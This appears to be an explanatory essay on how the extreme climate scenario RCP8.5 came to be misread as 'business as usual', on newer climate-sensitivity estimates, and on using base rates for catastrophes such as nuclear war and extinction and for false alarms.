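Climate models take a long time to run, so researchers wanted a small set of scenarios that everyone could share. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) describes how they reviewed 324 published scenarios, found 37 that met their criteria and settled on four levels of heating, from 2.6 to 8.5 watts per square metre. They chose an even number so that nobody would take a middle scenario for the most likely one.

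RCP8.5 was a "very high" baseline scenario, one that assumed no climate policy. Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011) built it in *RCP 8.5* by combining a large population, slow income growth and only modest improvements in technology. They subtitled their paper "A scenario of comparatively high greenhouse gas emissions". In Hausfather's model, it leads to 4.9°C of warming by 2100.

An extreme scenario is useful in research because the climate varies naturally from year to year, and a large increase in greenhouse gases makes their effect easier to distinguish from that variation. Toxicologists give mice large doses of a chemical for much the same reason.

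According to the 2011 overview, RCP8.5 was near the 90th percentile of baseline scenarios. This was its rank among published scenarios that assumed no climate policies, so it doesn't mean there was a 10% chance that emissions would be at least that high. If energy modellers had published another hundred baselines with less coal, RCP8.5 would have moved to a higher percentile without becoming any less likely.

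The high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 did not seem absurd when it was developed. In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster recall that global emissions had risen by 30% in a decade, clean energy was expensive and there were hardly any electric cars. But they think RCP8.5 was never the likely outcome, even for a world without climate policy.

### How it became "business as usual"

Many researchers and journalists came to describe RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen unless governments acted. According to Pielke (2026), in *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*, they did so because the other three scenarios in the set included climate policies, which left RCP8.5 as the only option for researchers who wanted to know what would happen without them.

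Researchers could have used baseline scenarios from outside the set of four. The 2011 overview noted that many baselines led to only about 6 watts of heating per square metre, and Hausfather and colleagues point out that total emissions in some were as low as in RCP4.5. As Pielke notes, the designers had warned researchers not to use RCP8.5 as a no-policy baseline for the other three scenarios. Each of the four came from a different model, with its own assumptions about population, economic growth and technology, so the difference in warming between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 did not measure what climate policy could achieve. The US government's 2018 National Climate Assessment nevertheless treated RCP8.5 as the world's current course and RCP4.5 as the result of successful policy.

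Pielke and Ritchie put much of the blame on the IPCC, which they say labelled RCP8.5 its only business-as-usual scenario. Hausfather and colleagues blame poor communication between the energy modellers who create scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Both explanations can be true without anyone having lied. Studies that assumed the highest emissions also produced the most striking results, which appealed to journals, university press offices and reporters.

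### The critics, and the end of RCP8.5

The early criticism of RCP8.5 was about coal. The scenario assumed that the world would burn about five times as much coal by 2100, and would turn coal into vehicle fuel once oil ran short. In 2017 the energy researchers Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for this.

In 2020, Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in Nature that people should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They thought RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off.

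In 2021, Pielke and Ritchie went much further, calling the continuing misuse of scenarios "one of the most significant failures of scientific integrity" of the century so far. They found that researchers published more than 8,500 papers using RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 from January 2020 to mid-June 2021. They also argued that the mistake about coal had affected milder scenarios. Even in a baseline that described a shift to sustainable growth, coal use did not fall below its current level until after 2080.

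SSP5-8.5 should have been a chance to correct the problem. When researchers published the new scenarios in 2017, they reported that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 could arise only under a narrow range of circumstances. The scenario still received top priority for the next round of climate modelling, largely because scientists wanted to compare the results with earlier ones.

In April 2026, Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design of the CMIP7 scenarios and wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". They cited the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent trends in emissions. The following month, President Trump said that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", according to Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

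Trump treated a scenario as a failed forecast. RCP8.5 described what would happen if emissions rose to a very high level, and they haven't. The scenario is implausible in 2026, but that doesn't show it was implausible in 2011, when modellers had less evidence about the price of solar panels and the future of coal.

In September, after the final emissions data came out, Hausfather calculated that the new top scenario would produce 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5. Its annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 are 55 billion tonnes, down from about 126 billion in the older scenario. The top scenarios in the three previous generations all produced between 4.6°C and 4.9°C, so this was the first substantial drop.

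Figures from earlier in 2026 may be out of date. Articles from the spring often give the high scenario's warming as about 3.5°C because the April paper used provisional emissions. Pielke (2026) found in *The Retreat Continues* that the final version of the scenario contained about a fifth less carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

### How much of the drop is progress

The old top scenario, SSP5-8.5, was roughly 1.7°C hotter than the path the world is on under current policies. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of that gap to real progress in climate policy and clean energy. The world was probably never heading for the remaining 1°C or so.

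The 0.7°C comes from a calculation that he, Peters and Piers Forster made in May. They needed an estimate of where the world would have been heading without the progress of recent years, so they took the baseline scenarios in a database compiled for the IPCC's last report. On average, these led to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. The provisional version of the medium scenario led to 2.8°C:

3.5 − 2.8 = 0.7

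With the final figures, the same subtraction gives 0.6°C of progress out of a gap of 1.8°C.

This estimate is rough because, as Hausfather and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can observe the world that would have existed without cheap solar power and climate laws. They also average the baselines, which treats each scenario as equally likely. That is hard to justify because nobody chose the scenarios to represent the odds. Because the database dates from 2022, some of its scenarios already include part of the fall in clean energy prices, which would make the progress look smaller than it was.

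Independent estimates suggest that the answer is about right. Before the Paris Agreement, the International Energy Agency expected about 3.5°C of warming without further action, and the research group Climate Action Tracker expected 3.6°C. By 2026 Climate Action Tracker had lowered its estimate for current policies to 2.6°C, a fall of 1°C.

None of these figures shows how much of the progress is due to policy. Solar panels might have become cheaper without the Paris Agreement, but American government research funding in the 1970s and later German and Japanese subsidies had already helped to make them cheap.

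### A failure of science or a misread stress test

Pielke and Ritchie conclude from the history of RCP8.5 that research and the press misled the public for years. Hausfather and colleagues think many people misread the scenario, which was a stress test, and that its retirement does little to weaken the case for worrying about the climate.

There is strong evidence that people were misled. The 2011 papers showed that RCP8.5 was at the high end even of scenarios without climate policy. A journalist who wrote in 2015 that the world would warm by almost 5°C unless governments acted was therefore being alarmist by the standards of the time, and a scientist who called the scenario "business as usual" was encouraging the mistake. The damage also went beyond newspapers. According to Pielke, banks, insurers, engineers and city planners rely on work built on these scenarios. A flood barrier designed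 for the wrong future may waste a great deal of money.

The number of papers that use a scenario is weaker evidence. Pielke estimates that researchers were still publishing about 30 studies a day with RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5 in 2026, but that count includes studies that use the scenario to explore an extreme as well as those that mislead readers by presenting it as the expected future.

Hausfather and colleagues are right that severe warming is still possible. Their estimate for current policies depends on the climate responding about as strongly as scientists expect, but the response might be stronger, and governments might abandon those policies. The high scenario has about a 60% chance of more than 4°C of warming by 2150 and about a 20% chance of 5°C. People born in the next few decades could live to see that warming. The IPCC has also concluded that a given amount of warming is more dangerous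 than it previously thought, so a lower temperature in 2100 reduces the expected harm by less than it might seem.

RCP8.5 was a well-described extreme scenario, and the alarmism came from people who presented it as a forecast. That label was misleading, but the danger continues. People who now cite the scenario's retirement as proof that the danger was imaginary make a similar mistake in the opposite direction, because they treat the removal of one extreme path as evidence about all the others.

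The most hopeful scenarios also had problems. SSP1-1.9, the lowest of the previous generation, assumed that global emissions would start to fall rapidly in 2020, but they didn't. Its replacement, the very low scenario, allows warming to reach about 1.8°C around the middle of the century before it falls again, and Hausfather puts the chance of exceeding 1.5°C in that scenario at about 90%. The low-to-negative scenario requires people to remove 2,360 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air by 2150, equal to about 60 years of emissions at the present rate, partly with technologies that barely exist. A politician who describes such a path as the likely result of current promises understates the danger, just as people who called RCP8.5 business as usual overstated it.

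### Why averaging climate models can mislead

Climate models project different amounts of warming from the same emissions. Scientists often compare them by their transient climate response. They increase the carbon dioxide in a model by 1% a year until it has doubled, which takes about 70 years, and measure how much the simulated world has warmed by then. In CMIP6, the previous generation of models, the response ranged from about 1.3°C to 3°C.

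Averaging projections that disagree works well if their errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, like a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox. But climate models often share code and assumptions, and some research centres contribute several versions of the same model. Suppose three models give 1.8°C and two give 2.8°C. The average is 2.2°C, which matches none of their results. If one of the centres with a hotter model submits a second version that also gives 2.8°C, the average rises to 2.3°C, although there is no new evidence about the climate.

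This became a practical problem with CMIP6 because an unusual number of its models ran hot. In 2021 the IPCC judged that the transient climate response was very likely between 1.2°C and 2.4°C. Boardman, Clarke and colleagues (2026) note in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* that more models were above that range than below it. Even with moderate emissions, several of the hot models simulate more than 3°C of warming by mid-century. A simple average counts those models as much as any others, and a headline that reports only the hottest leaves out the rest.

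Scientists try to correct for this by comparing the models with observed warming. They plot the warming each model simulates for recent decades against its transient climate response and draw a line through the points. They then find the observed warming on the line and read off the matching response. Studies published in 2019 and 2020 did this and concluded that the hottest models were probably wrong.

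### Were the hot models right after all?

In August 2026, Aris reported in the news story *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official* that the discarded models had been correct and that current policies would lead to 3.25°C of warming instead of 2.6°C.

The story was about a study by Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future*. They estimated the transient climate response at 1.9°C to 2.6°C. The middle of that range, 2.25°C, is 25% higher than the IPCC's best estimate of 1.8°C.

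The earlier comparisons mostly used temperatures from 1981 to 2014. Gyuleva and colleagues found that natural variation, especially in Pacific Ocean temperatures, had temporarily reduced warming in those years. Correcting for this and adding data up to 2024 raised the estimate by about 0.3°C.

The other reason was a measurement that does not rely on surface temperatures. Since 2001, satellites have recorded how much sunlight the Earth absorbs and how much heat it sends back into space. The difference, called the Earth's energy imbalance, has grown faster than models projected, according to Carbon Brief's *Guest post*. Gyuleva and colleagues looked at the trends in sunlight and outgoing heat separately and found that the hotter models matched them better. This test alone gave a response of between 1.8°C and 3.0°C.

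The new range comes from the overlap between the temperature and satellite results, and its upper end depends on which years of temperature data are used. The researchers used temperatures since 2001, because warming may have sped up, and got an upper limit of 2.6°C. Temperatures since 1981, which are less affected by short-term variation, would have given 2.3°C. In a shorter summary of the work, Gyuleva and colleagues warn that estimates from shorter and more recent trends are "much more uncertain". They also had only one set of satellite data, and almost none of the models could reproduce both the temperature and the satellite trends.

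Boardman and colleagues came to a different conclusion in June. They used 31 models and compared average temperatures in 1975–1985 with those in 2014–2024, so their data included the record heat of 2023 and 2024. They estimated a response of 1.81°C, with a range of 1.28°C to 2.33°C, which is only slightly higher than they would have got with data up to 2019.

The two ranges overlap between 1.9°C and 2.33°C, so both could be right. The main disagreement is over how much to trust the satellite measurements and the past two decades. Aris quotes the climate scientist Drew Shindell, who welcomed the correction for natural variation but was not yet convinced that the radiation trends were a good test of models. For now, the study by Gyuleva and colleagues is a good reason to take the upper part of existing ranges more seriously, but not to replace those ranges.

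The news story claimed much more than this. Its subtitle called the models that scientists had thrown out "the accurate ones", but Gyuleva and colleagues wrote only that such models were becoming harder to rule out entirely. The hottest of them, at about 3°C, are outside even the new range. The figure of 3.25°C is 2.6°C increased by 25%, which also scales up the warming that thermometers have already measured. Aris makes a larger mistake about timing when he writes that the world is on course for 2.7°C to 3.1°C by 2050. Under Hausfather's medium scenario, warming reaches about 2°C in 2050 and 3°C only around 2110.

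A 5–95% range includes only the uncertainty built into the model, though. Hausfather set up his model to agree with the IPCC's 2021 assessment of how sensitive the climate is. If Gyuleva and colleagues are right that it is more sensitive, the figures in every row of his table are too low.

### When a worst case is the right tool

A worst case helps show whether something would survive bad luck. Dam owners need to know what an extreme flood would do even if they don't expect one, because a dam failure might kill thousands of people. Van Vuuren and colleagues designed their high scenario for similar questions, such as what happens if climate policy largely fails, whether the planet might pass a tipping point, and at what temperature people's usual ways of coping would stop working.

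The same scenario is a poor guide to what will probably happen. An economist who uses it to calculate the expected damage from climate change will overestimate the damage, and a government that compares it with a low scenario will exaggerate the benefits of its policies. Those calculations need a range of outcomes and some estimate of how likely each one is. Pielke argues that climate modellers and decision makers need different scenarios, but that one set has been used for both. The new set may cause the same problem. Van Vuuren and colleagues write that its high scenario is clearly not "business as usual" and its medium one is not "most likely", but Pielke expects some people to ignore the warning about the high one.

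A worst case also has to make sense as a whole, and the worst values of all its variables may not be possible together. For example, some researchers combined the very high emissions of RCP8.5 with the poor and divided world of another scenario, SSP3, to see how badly people might suffer. Dozens of studies have used this combination, according to Pielke, even though the scenarios' developers had marked it as implausible.

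Another mistake is to quote the extreme end of an extreme scenario. The upper limit for the high scenario is 4.4°C, so a newspaper could truthfully write, "World could warm by 4.4°C by 2100." But that much warming would require emissions to be about as high as they plausibly can be and the climate to respond more strongly than in 95% of the model versions. A properly labelled version would be: "If governments roll back their climate policies and emissions rise as high as is plausible, there is about a 5% chance of more than 4.4°C of warming by 2100. The middle estimate is 3.3°C on that path and 2.9°C under current policies. The scientists who designed the scenarios have not estimated how likely such a rollback is."

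## Choosing a base rate

Climate models can show what would happen if governments abandoned their climate policies, but not how likely governments are to do so. No model can calculate the odds of a nuclear war either. For dangers like these, readers can start with a base rate, which is how often the event happened in similar past cases. Forecasters call those cases a reference class.

People often confuse two base rates. One is how often a type of catastrophe happens, and the other is how often warnings about it turn out to be wrong. In Finley's tornado records, tornadoes occurred in about 1.8% of cases, and 72% of his tornado warnings were wrong. Someone who knew only how often he was wrong might have ignored him, although a tornado was about 15 times as likely as usual after one of his warnings.

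The share of false alarms also depends on how readily the forecaster issues warnings. If Finley had warned of tornadoes twice as often, a larger share of his warnings would probably have been false, even though the number of tornadoes would have been the same.

### Counting past catastrophes

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He found 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population in less than a decade, including both world wars, the 1918 flu and several famines in India and China. That is a rate of about 2% a year.

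No event since 1500 has killed 10% of humanity so quickly. Steinhardt noticed that among events that killed at least 1%, the chance of a catastrophe was roughly inversely proportional to the share of people it killed. An event that kills 10% should therefore be a tenth as likely as one that kills 1%, with a chance of about 0.2% a year, or 5% over 25 years. A direct count gives 0.1% a year, since only the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian killed more than 10% in the past 2,000 years. A factor of two is good agreement, given that historians partly guess at old death tolls and have probably missed some early disasters.

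The choice of period makes a bigger difference.

| Period | Events that killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 2026 | 11 | 2% |
| 1900 to 1950 | 4 | 8% |
| 1946 to 2026 | 0 | ? |

Somebody could alarm people by counting only from 1900 to 1950, or reassure them by starting in 1946. The rate in the last row is zero, but 81 years without such a catastrophe don't show that there will never be another.

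### Estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened

Laplace's rule of succession, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, is a way to avoid an estimate of zero. If an event has happened in *s* of the past *n* years, the rule puts the chance that it will happen next year at:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates an event's yearly probability by adding two imaginary years to the record, one with the event and one without. After 81 years without an event, the estimate is 1/83, or about 1.2%. The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every yearly probability from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Each year without the event makes the high probabilities less believable, and the estimate is the average of all the probabilities, weighted by how believable each one is.

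The "rule of three" gives an upper limit. If the yearly risk is *p*, the chance of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule uses 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 81 quiet years, the upper limit is 3/81, or 3.7% a year. If the true risk were higher, the chance of 81 quiet years in a row would be less than 1 in 20. The rule gives no lower limit, because a risk of zero would also produce 81 quiet years.

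Both rules assume that the risk is the same every year and that one year's outcome doesn't affect the next. They also use only the count, so they would give the same answer for a nuclear war as for an alien invasion. They are therefore useful mainly as a starting point when people know very little else.

### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since. By August 2026 that made 81 years. Laplace's rule can also estimate the chance that the peace will end before the hundredth anniversary in 2045, which is another 19 years. After *n* quiet years, the chance of at least one event in the next *m* years is:

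*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1) = 19/101 ≈ 19%

Compounding 1.2% over 19 years gives a slightly higher figure, 21%, because it doesn't lower the estimate after each further quiet year. Counting in months instead of years makes almost no difference. At the rule of three's limit of 3.7% a year, the chance by 2045 would be about 51%. The record alone is compatible with anything from no risk to about even odds.

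The estimated chance of nuclear use depends on whether 1945 is included. Including it gives one year of nuclear use out of 82, so Laplace's rule puts the yearly chance at 2/84, or 2.4%, and the chance by 2045 at 34%. Leaving it out guarantees a count of zero, because the count then starts just after the only known case, and that looks biased. But 1945 may be a poor guide to the present, because only one country had the bomb then and it had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation.

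The risk probably hasn't been constant either. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If he was right, the risk that year was around 30 times the 1.2% average.

A more basic problem is that the rule doesn't account for severity. Since 1945, nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war or killed 10 million people with one. Both counts are zero, so the rule gives a 19% chance of each by 2045. But some nuclear attacks would kill fewer than 10 million people, so the larger disaster must be less likely than nuclear use. It makes more sense to apply the rule to any use of a nuclear weapon and then estimate separately what share of such attacks would become a catastrophe.

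### What experts expect by 2045

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The experts had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. Members of the public recruited through Facebook advertisements gave a median of 10%.

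When the survey began in 2024, Laplace's rule would have put the chance of any nuclear use by 2045 at about 21%. If that was right, the experts' 5% implies that about one use in four would lead to a catastrophe, and the superforecasters' 1% implies about one in twenty. Neither fraction is obviously unreasonable, because a nuclear attack might be a single small weapon fired at a military target, or it might lead to all-out war. Anyone who thinks either group is badly wrong should be able to say whether they disagree about the chance of any use or about what would happen next.

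The experts also knew things that a count of quiet years leaves out. For instance, the median expert saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The less worried participants counted the quiet years as evidence, pointing to the long success of deterrence.

Williams and colleagues list earlier surveys too. Converting the answers to yearly rates makes them easier to compare.

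| Survey | Event | Median expert's answer, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | A nuclear attack | 2.2% |
| 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat | 0.7% |
| 2024 | More than 10 million deaths | 0.25% |
| 2022 | Death of at least a tenth of humanity | 0.11% |

The experts generally gave lower odds for worse outcomes, as they should. The superforecasters' answers are harder to reconcile. In 2022 they put the risk of a nuclear war killing a tenth of humanity at about 0.05% a year, and in 2024 they gave about 0.05% for the death of 10 million people, or about one person in 800. These were different groups, so they didn't necessarily contradict themselves, but the match suggests that even skilled forecasters may pay too little attention to the size of an improbable disaster. Williams and colleagues note that most of the evidence for such forecasters' skill comes from questions about the next one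 to six months.

### Survivors' records can make fatal risks look small

If a thousand planets like the Earth each had a 2% chance every year of a war that kills everyone, about 195 of them would still have people after 81 years. Historians on all 195 would report 81 years without such a war, and if they used Laplace's rule they would put the yearly risk at 1.2%, which is too low. If the true risk were 5%, only about 16 planets would still have people, but their historians would report the same 81 years without such a war.

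This is an example of observation selection, in which the evidence people can see depends on their being alive to see it. It affects estimates of human extinction most, because no one can look back on the extinction of their own species. The effect is small for a disaster that leaves most people alive. If a nuclear war had killed 10 million people in 1970, billions of survivors would remember it, so the 81-year record is fairly good evidence about wars of that size.

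Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, asked what people can still learn from their own survival. They considered only natural dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, including any that scientists haven't discovered. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction risk is a constant *μ*, the chance of surviving for *t* years is:

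e^(−*μt*)

If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one in ten chance of lasting 200,000 years, and at 1 in 14,000 the chance would have been about one in a million. The researchers therefore conclude that the natural risk is likely to be below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. The rule of three, which uses the same formula with a 5% cut-off, gives a limit of 1 in 67,000. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the likely limit to 1 in 870,000.

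One objection is that people had to survive for a long time before they could develop science and date fossils. Perhaps every species that does this has a long past, however lucky it was to survive. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with four models of how long a species takes to reach that point.

In the simplest model, the breakthrough that leads to science is equally likely each year. If it usually takes a million years, but species usually die out after a thousand, nearly all of them die out before developing science. The few that succeed do so early, after about a thousand years on average, so their scientists would find that their species had a short past, unlike ours. A long record of survival is therefore still evidence of a low extinction risk. Even if the breakthrough is extremely improbable, the upper limit on that risk rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in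 53,000.

The results were similar when the breakthrough became more likely over time or required a few separate steps. The record becomes useless only if science takes a nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years to develop and almost never arrives early. The researchers think this is implausible because human development has been so uneven. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

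Extinction rates for other species provide a check that depends less on whether humans have been lucky. The highest estimate the researchers cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, well below the about 12 per million they give as the likely upper limit for humans. *Homo erectus* survived for more than 1.7 million years.

This research makes it very hard to defend any warning that natural causes will probably wipe out humanity within a few centuries. The 2022 tournament experts' estimate of about 0.08% a year is more than ten times even the looser natural limit of 1 in 14,000 a year, so nearly all of that risk would have to come from people.

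But the limits don't apply to dangers that people have created or made worse, because nuclear weapons and engineered viruses didn't exist for nearly all of the 200,000 years our ancestors survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect these risks are much greater. They calculate that if Kennedy's odds were right and one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 alone was more than four times their looser limit. Both inputs are guesses, so this is much weaker evidence than the fossils.

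### How often are warnings false?

The other base rate is how often warnings turn out to be wrong. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a study for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often governments had regulated a danger that wasn't real. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation, then compared each with scientific reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization.

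| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| The risk was real | 28 | Passive smoking and lung cancer |
| People raised an alarm, but governments did not regulate | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Hair dyes and certain cancers |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
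| The regulation was needless | 4 | Warning labels on saccharin |

The other three needless measures were the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976, the US government's reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner think most of these decisions were reasonable at the time. Saccharin, for example, caused bladder cancer in rats, and regulators had no way of knowing it would not do the same in people. The saccharin alarm was false, but a warning that accurately described the rat studies would not have been alarmist.

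Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of needless regulation is "misplaced" and that such mistakes are rare compared with failures to act. The first conclusion is partly justified. Most of the 88 alleged cases of needless regulation came from a few works by critics of regulation, who had good reason to choose convincing examples. If only four of the 88 clearly hold up, that is a reason to be wary of such lists.

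The study doesn't show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false, because the 88 cases weren't a random sample of all warnings. Critics had no reason to list warnings that everyone now accepts, such as the one about smoking and lung cancer, and they may have missed many false alarms that were quickly forgotten. The study also didn't count failures to act, so it can't show that they are more common than false alarms.

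The definition makes false alarms hard to find. Hansen and Tickner required at least "high confidence" that there was no harm, meaning a probability of 67% or more, and it is difficult to prove that something is harmless. They note that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A mild risk that was exaggerated would also count as a real risk. Acid rain counts as real because it damaged certain sensitive forests, whether or not everything people said about it was true.

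The study also excluded scares that never led to regulation. This makes sense in a study of regulation, but not for estimating how often warnings are wrong. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism, one of the best-known false alarms of recent decades, isn't among the four false alarms the study counted.

Different decisions about what to count produce very different results from the same list:

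- Four of all 88 cases is 5%.
- Four of the 32 settled cases (the 28 real risks and the four needless regulations) is 13%.
- If all 11 unregulated alarms were false, the figure would be 15 of 43, or 35%.
- If all 32 unsettled risks also turned out to be harmless, it would be 47 of 75, or 63%.

None of these is the false-alarm rate for warnings in general. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

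### "They were wrong before"

Many people argue that a new warning is probably false because earlier ones were. In 1830 the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay asked why people who could see only improvement behind them should expect only deterioration ahead. In 1990 the economist Julian Simon complained that when one predicted disaster fails to arrive, "the doomsayers skip to another".

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tried to establish a base rate for alarms like the one about global warming. They asked experts for past examples and searched the literature for more. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green, 2011) reports that they collected 71 suggestions and kept 26. Each had to involve a forecast of human catastrophe caused by people's effects on the environment, support from experts, politicians and the media, and calls for strong action. They judged that none of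 the 26 forecasts was accurate, and that governments acted on 23 of the alarms and did harm in 20 cases. In *Forecasting global climate change* (2014), Green and Armstrong concluded that there was no need to worry about climate change.

*Research on Forecasting for the Manmade Global Warming Alarm* (Armstrong, Green and Soon, 2011) uses a list of past alarms, which is better than quoting one or two embarrassing predictions, but its scoring is hard to believe. It counts warnings about lead in petrol and brain damage, asbestos and lung disease, and the health effects of passive smoking as false alarms, though all three dangers are well established. About eight subjects on the list also appear among Hansen and Tickner's real risks, although the exact claims sometimes differ. Hansen and Tickner, who are sympathetic to precaution, found few false alarms, while Armstrong, Green and Soon, who are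 hostile to climate regulation, found only false alarms, so a reader should check how each group scored its cases before using either total.

In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) checked two of Green and Armstrong's forecast ratings, both for cases he knew well. Green and Armstrong rated a forecast −1 if the effect went in the wrong direction, 0 if there was little or no effect, and +1 if the forecast was accurate. They gave −1 to the warning that radon gas in homes causes lung cancer, which would mean that radon protects people. Gelman, who had worked on radon for years, pointed out that few experts believe it is protective. Green and Armstrong also gave −1 to the claim that electrical wiring causes cancer, which Gelman thought should be 0.

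Gelman also doubted that the cases were comparable with climate change. Experts thought that radon caused several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States, which is serious but limited. A warning about flooded countries and melting ice caps is about a much larger danger, and a record of mistakes about small risks may not be much evidence about large ones. He was still open to the idea that people could learn something about big dangers from smaller ones.

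One false alarm shows only that a warning can be false, but most people who argue from past false alarms cite just one. They say, for instance, that people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be fine, and so AI will be fine too. The simplest reply is that other warnings, such as those about tobacco and leaded petrol, were right, and many of the people who gave them were ignored for too long. If the speaker went looking for a false alarm, finding one is almost no evidence that the new warning is false, because there would be plenty to find whether 10% or 90% of warnings were false.

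People who worry about a danger make the same mistake when they cite a single sceptic who was wrong. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed useful atomic energy in 1933, and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. That story is a good reason not to be completely certain that something is impossible, but it doesn't make any particular invention likely, since sceptics have also been right, for example about perpetual motion machines.

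The argument from past false alarms is even weaker for warnings of human extinction. Every such warning whose date has passed was false, but if one had come true, nobody would be alive to count it. People would therefore find the same record whether extinction had been very unlikely or they had been extremely lucky.

Past failures still show that support from experts and newspapers isn't enough to make a warning true. They are also good evidence against a new warning that depends on the same reasoning. Green and Armstrong's list includes three warnings that population growth would cause famine, from Thomas Malthus in 1798, Paul Ehrlich in 1968, and Donella Meadows and her colleagues in 1972. Someone who makes a fourth should explain why farmers will not increase food production this time. A warning about a new virus doesn't rely on that reasoning, so Malthus's mistake is hardly relevant to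 it.

### Changing the reference class

Two people can agree about every historical fact and still get very different base rates because they choose different reference classes. Steinhardt's essay includes an example about AI. If the reference class is new technologies, the base rate looks very low because, he writes, people have developed many of them and none has caused a catastrophe that killed 1% of humanity within a decade.

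Another possible reference class is the arrival of a new and very capable competitor. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, as humans spread around the world, 34% of mammal species weighing at least 10 kilograms died out, including 79% of those weighing more than a tonne. Steinhardt follows researchers who think humans were the main cause in many regions and that changes in climate made the losses worse. If AI belongs in this class, the base rate looks alarming.

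Neither comparison settles the matter, because people mainly disagree about which one AI resembles more. Steinhardt looks for features that past catastrophes have shared, such as the ability to replicate and spread, or to coordinate in pursuit of resources and power. He thinks AI has several of these. This is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't provide a probability, and someone could equally list features that AI shares with harmless technologies.

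Steinhardt defends base rates against the objection that the modern world is too different from the past, arguing that a base rate helps to identify which differences matter. For example, better food production is a good reason to expect fewer famines than in 1800. He considers the long gap since the last world war weaker evidence of lasting peace, because in his view American dominance helped to keep the peace and may be ending.

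For nuclear war, the possible classes are less far apart, but the choice still matters. The estimates below all run to 2045.

| Basis | Outcome | Chance by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear use in 81 years | Any use in war | 19% |
| The same record, including 1945 | Any use in war | 34% |
| Two wars since 1500 | A war of any kind that kills at least 1% of humanity | 7% |
| The same two wars, counting from 1900 | A war of any kind that kills at least 1% of humanity | 26% |
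| Experts in 2024 | More than 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons | 5% |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | More than 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons | 1% |

The two wars counted are the world wars, so moving the start of the count from 1500 to 1900 nearly quadruples the estimate without changing the number of wars. Starting in 1900 is reasonable because industrial weapons made wars deadlier after that date, but a count that begins shortly before the two worst wars in modern history is likely to exaggerate how common such wars are.

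Averaging the six figures would be a mistake, because they describe three different outcomes and several of them use the same history. An honest writer would choose the reference classes before calculating the results, report more than one, and explain which seems closest to the case and why. A short version might read: "No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That record alone suggests a roughly 20% to 35% chance that one will by 2045, and an attack might kill far fewer than 10 million people. In 2024, the median expert put the chance of an attack or war that kills more than 10 million at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%."

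A warning of a 5% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 is therefore well within the range the evidence supports. Claiming that a catastrophe will probably happen requires strong evidence that the world has become much more dangerous than its record suggests, such as signs that two nuclear powers are about to go to war. Strong evidence is also needed to call the risk negligible, because 81 years without a nuclear catastrophe are not nearly enough to show that.

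## Allowing for warnings that were acted on

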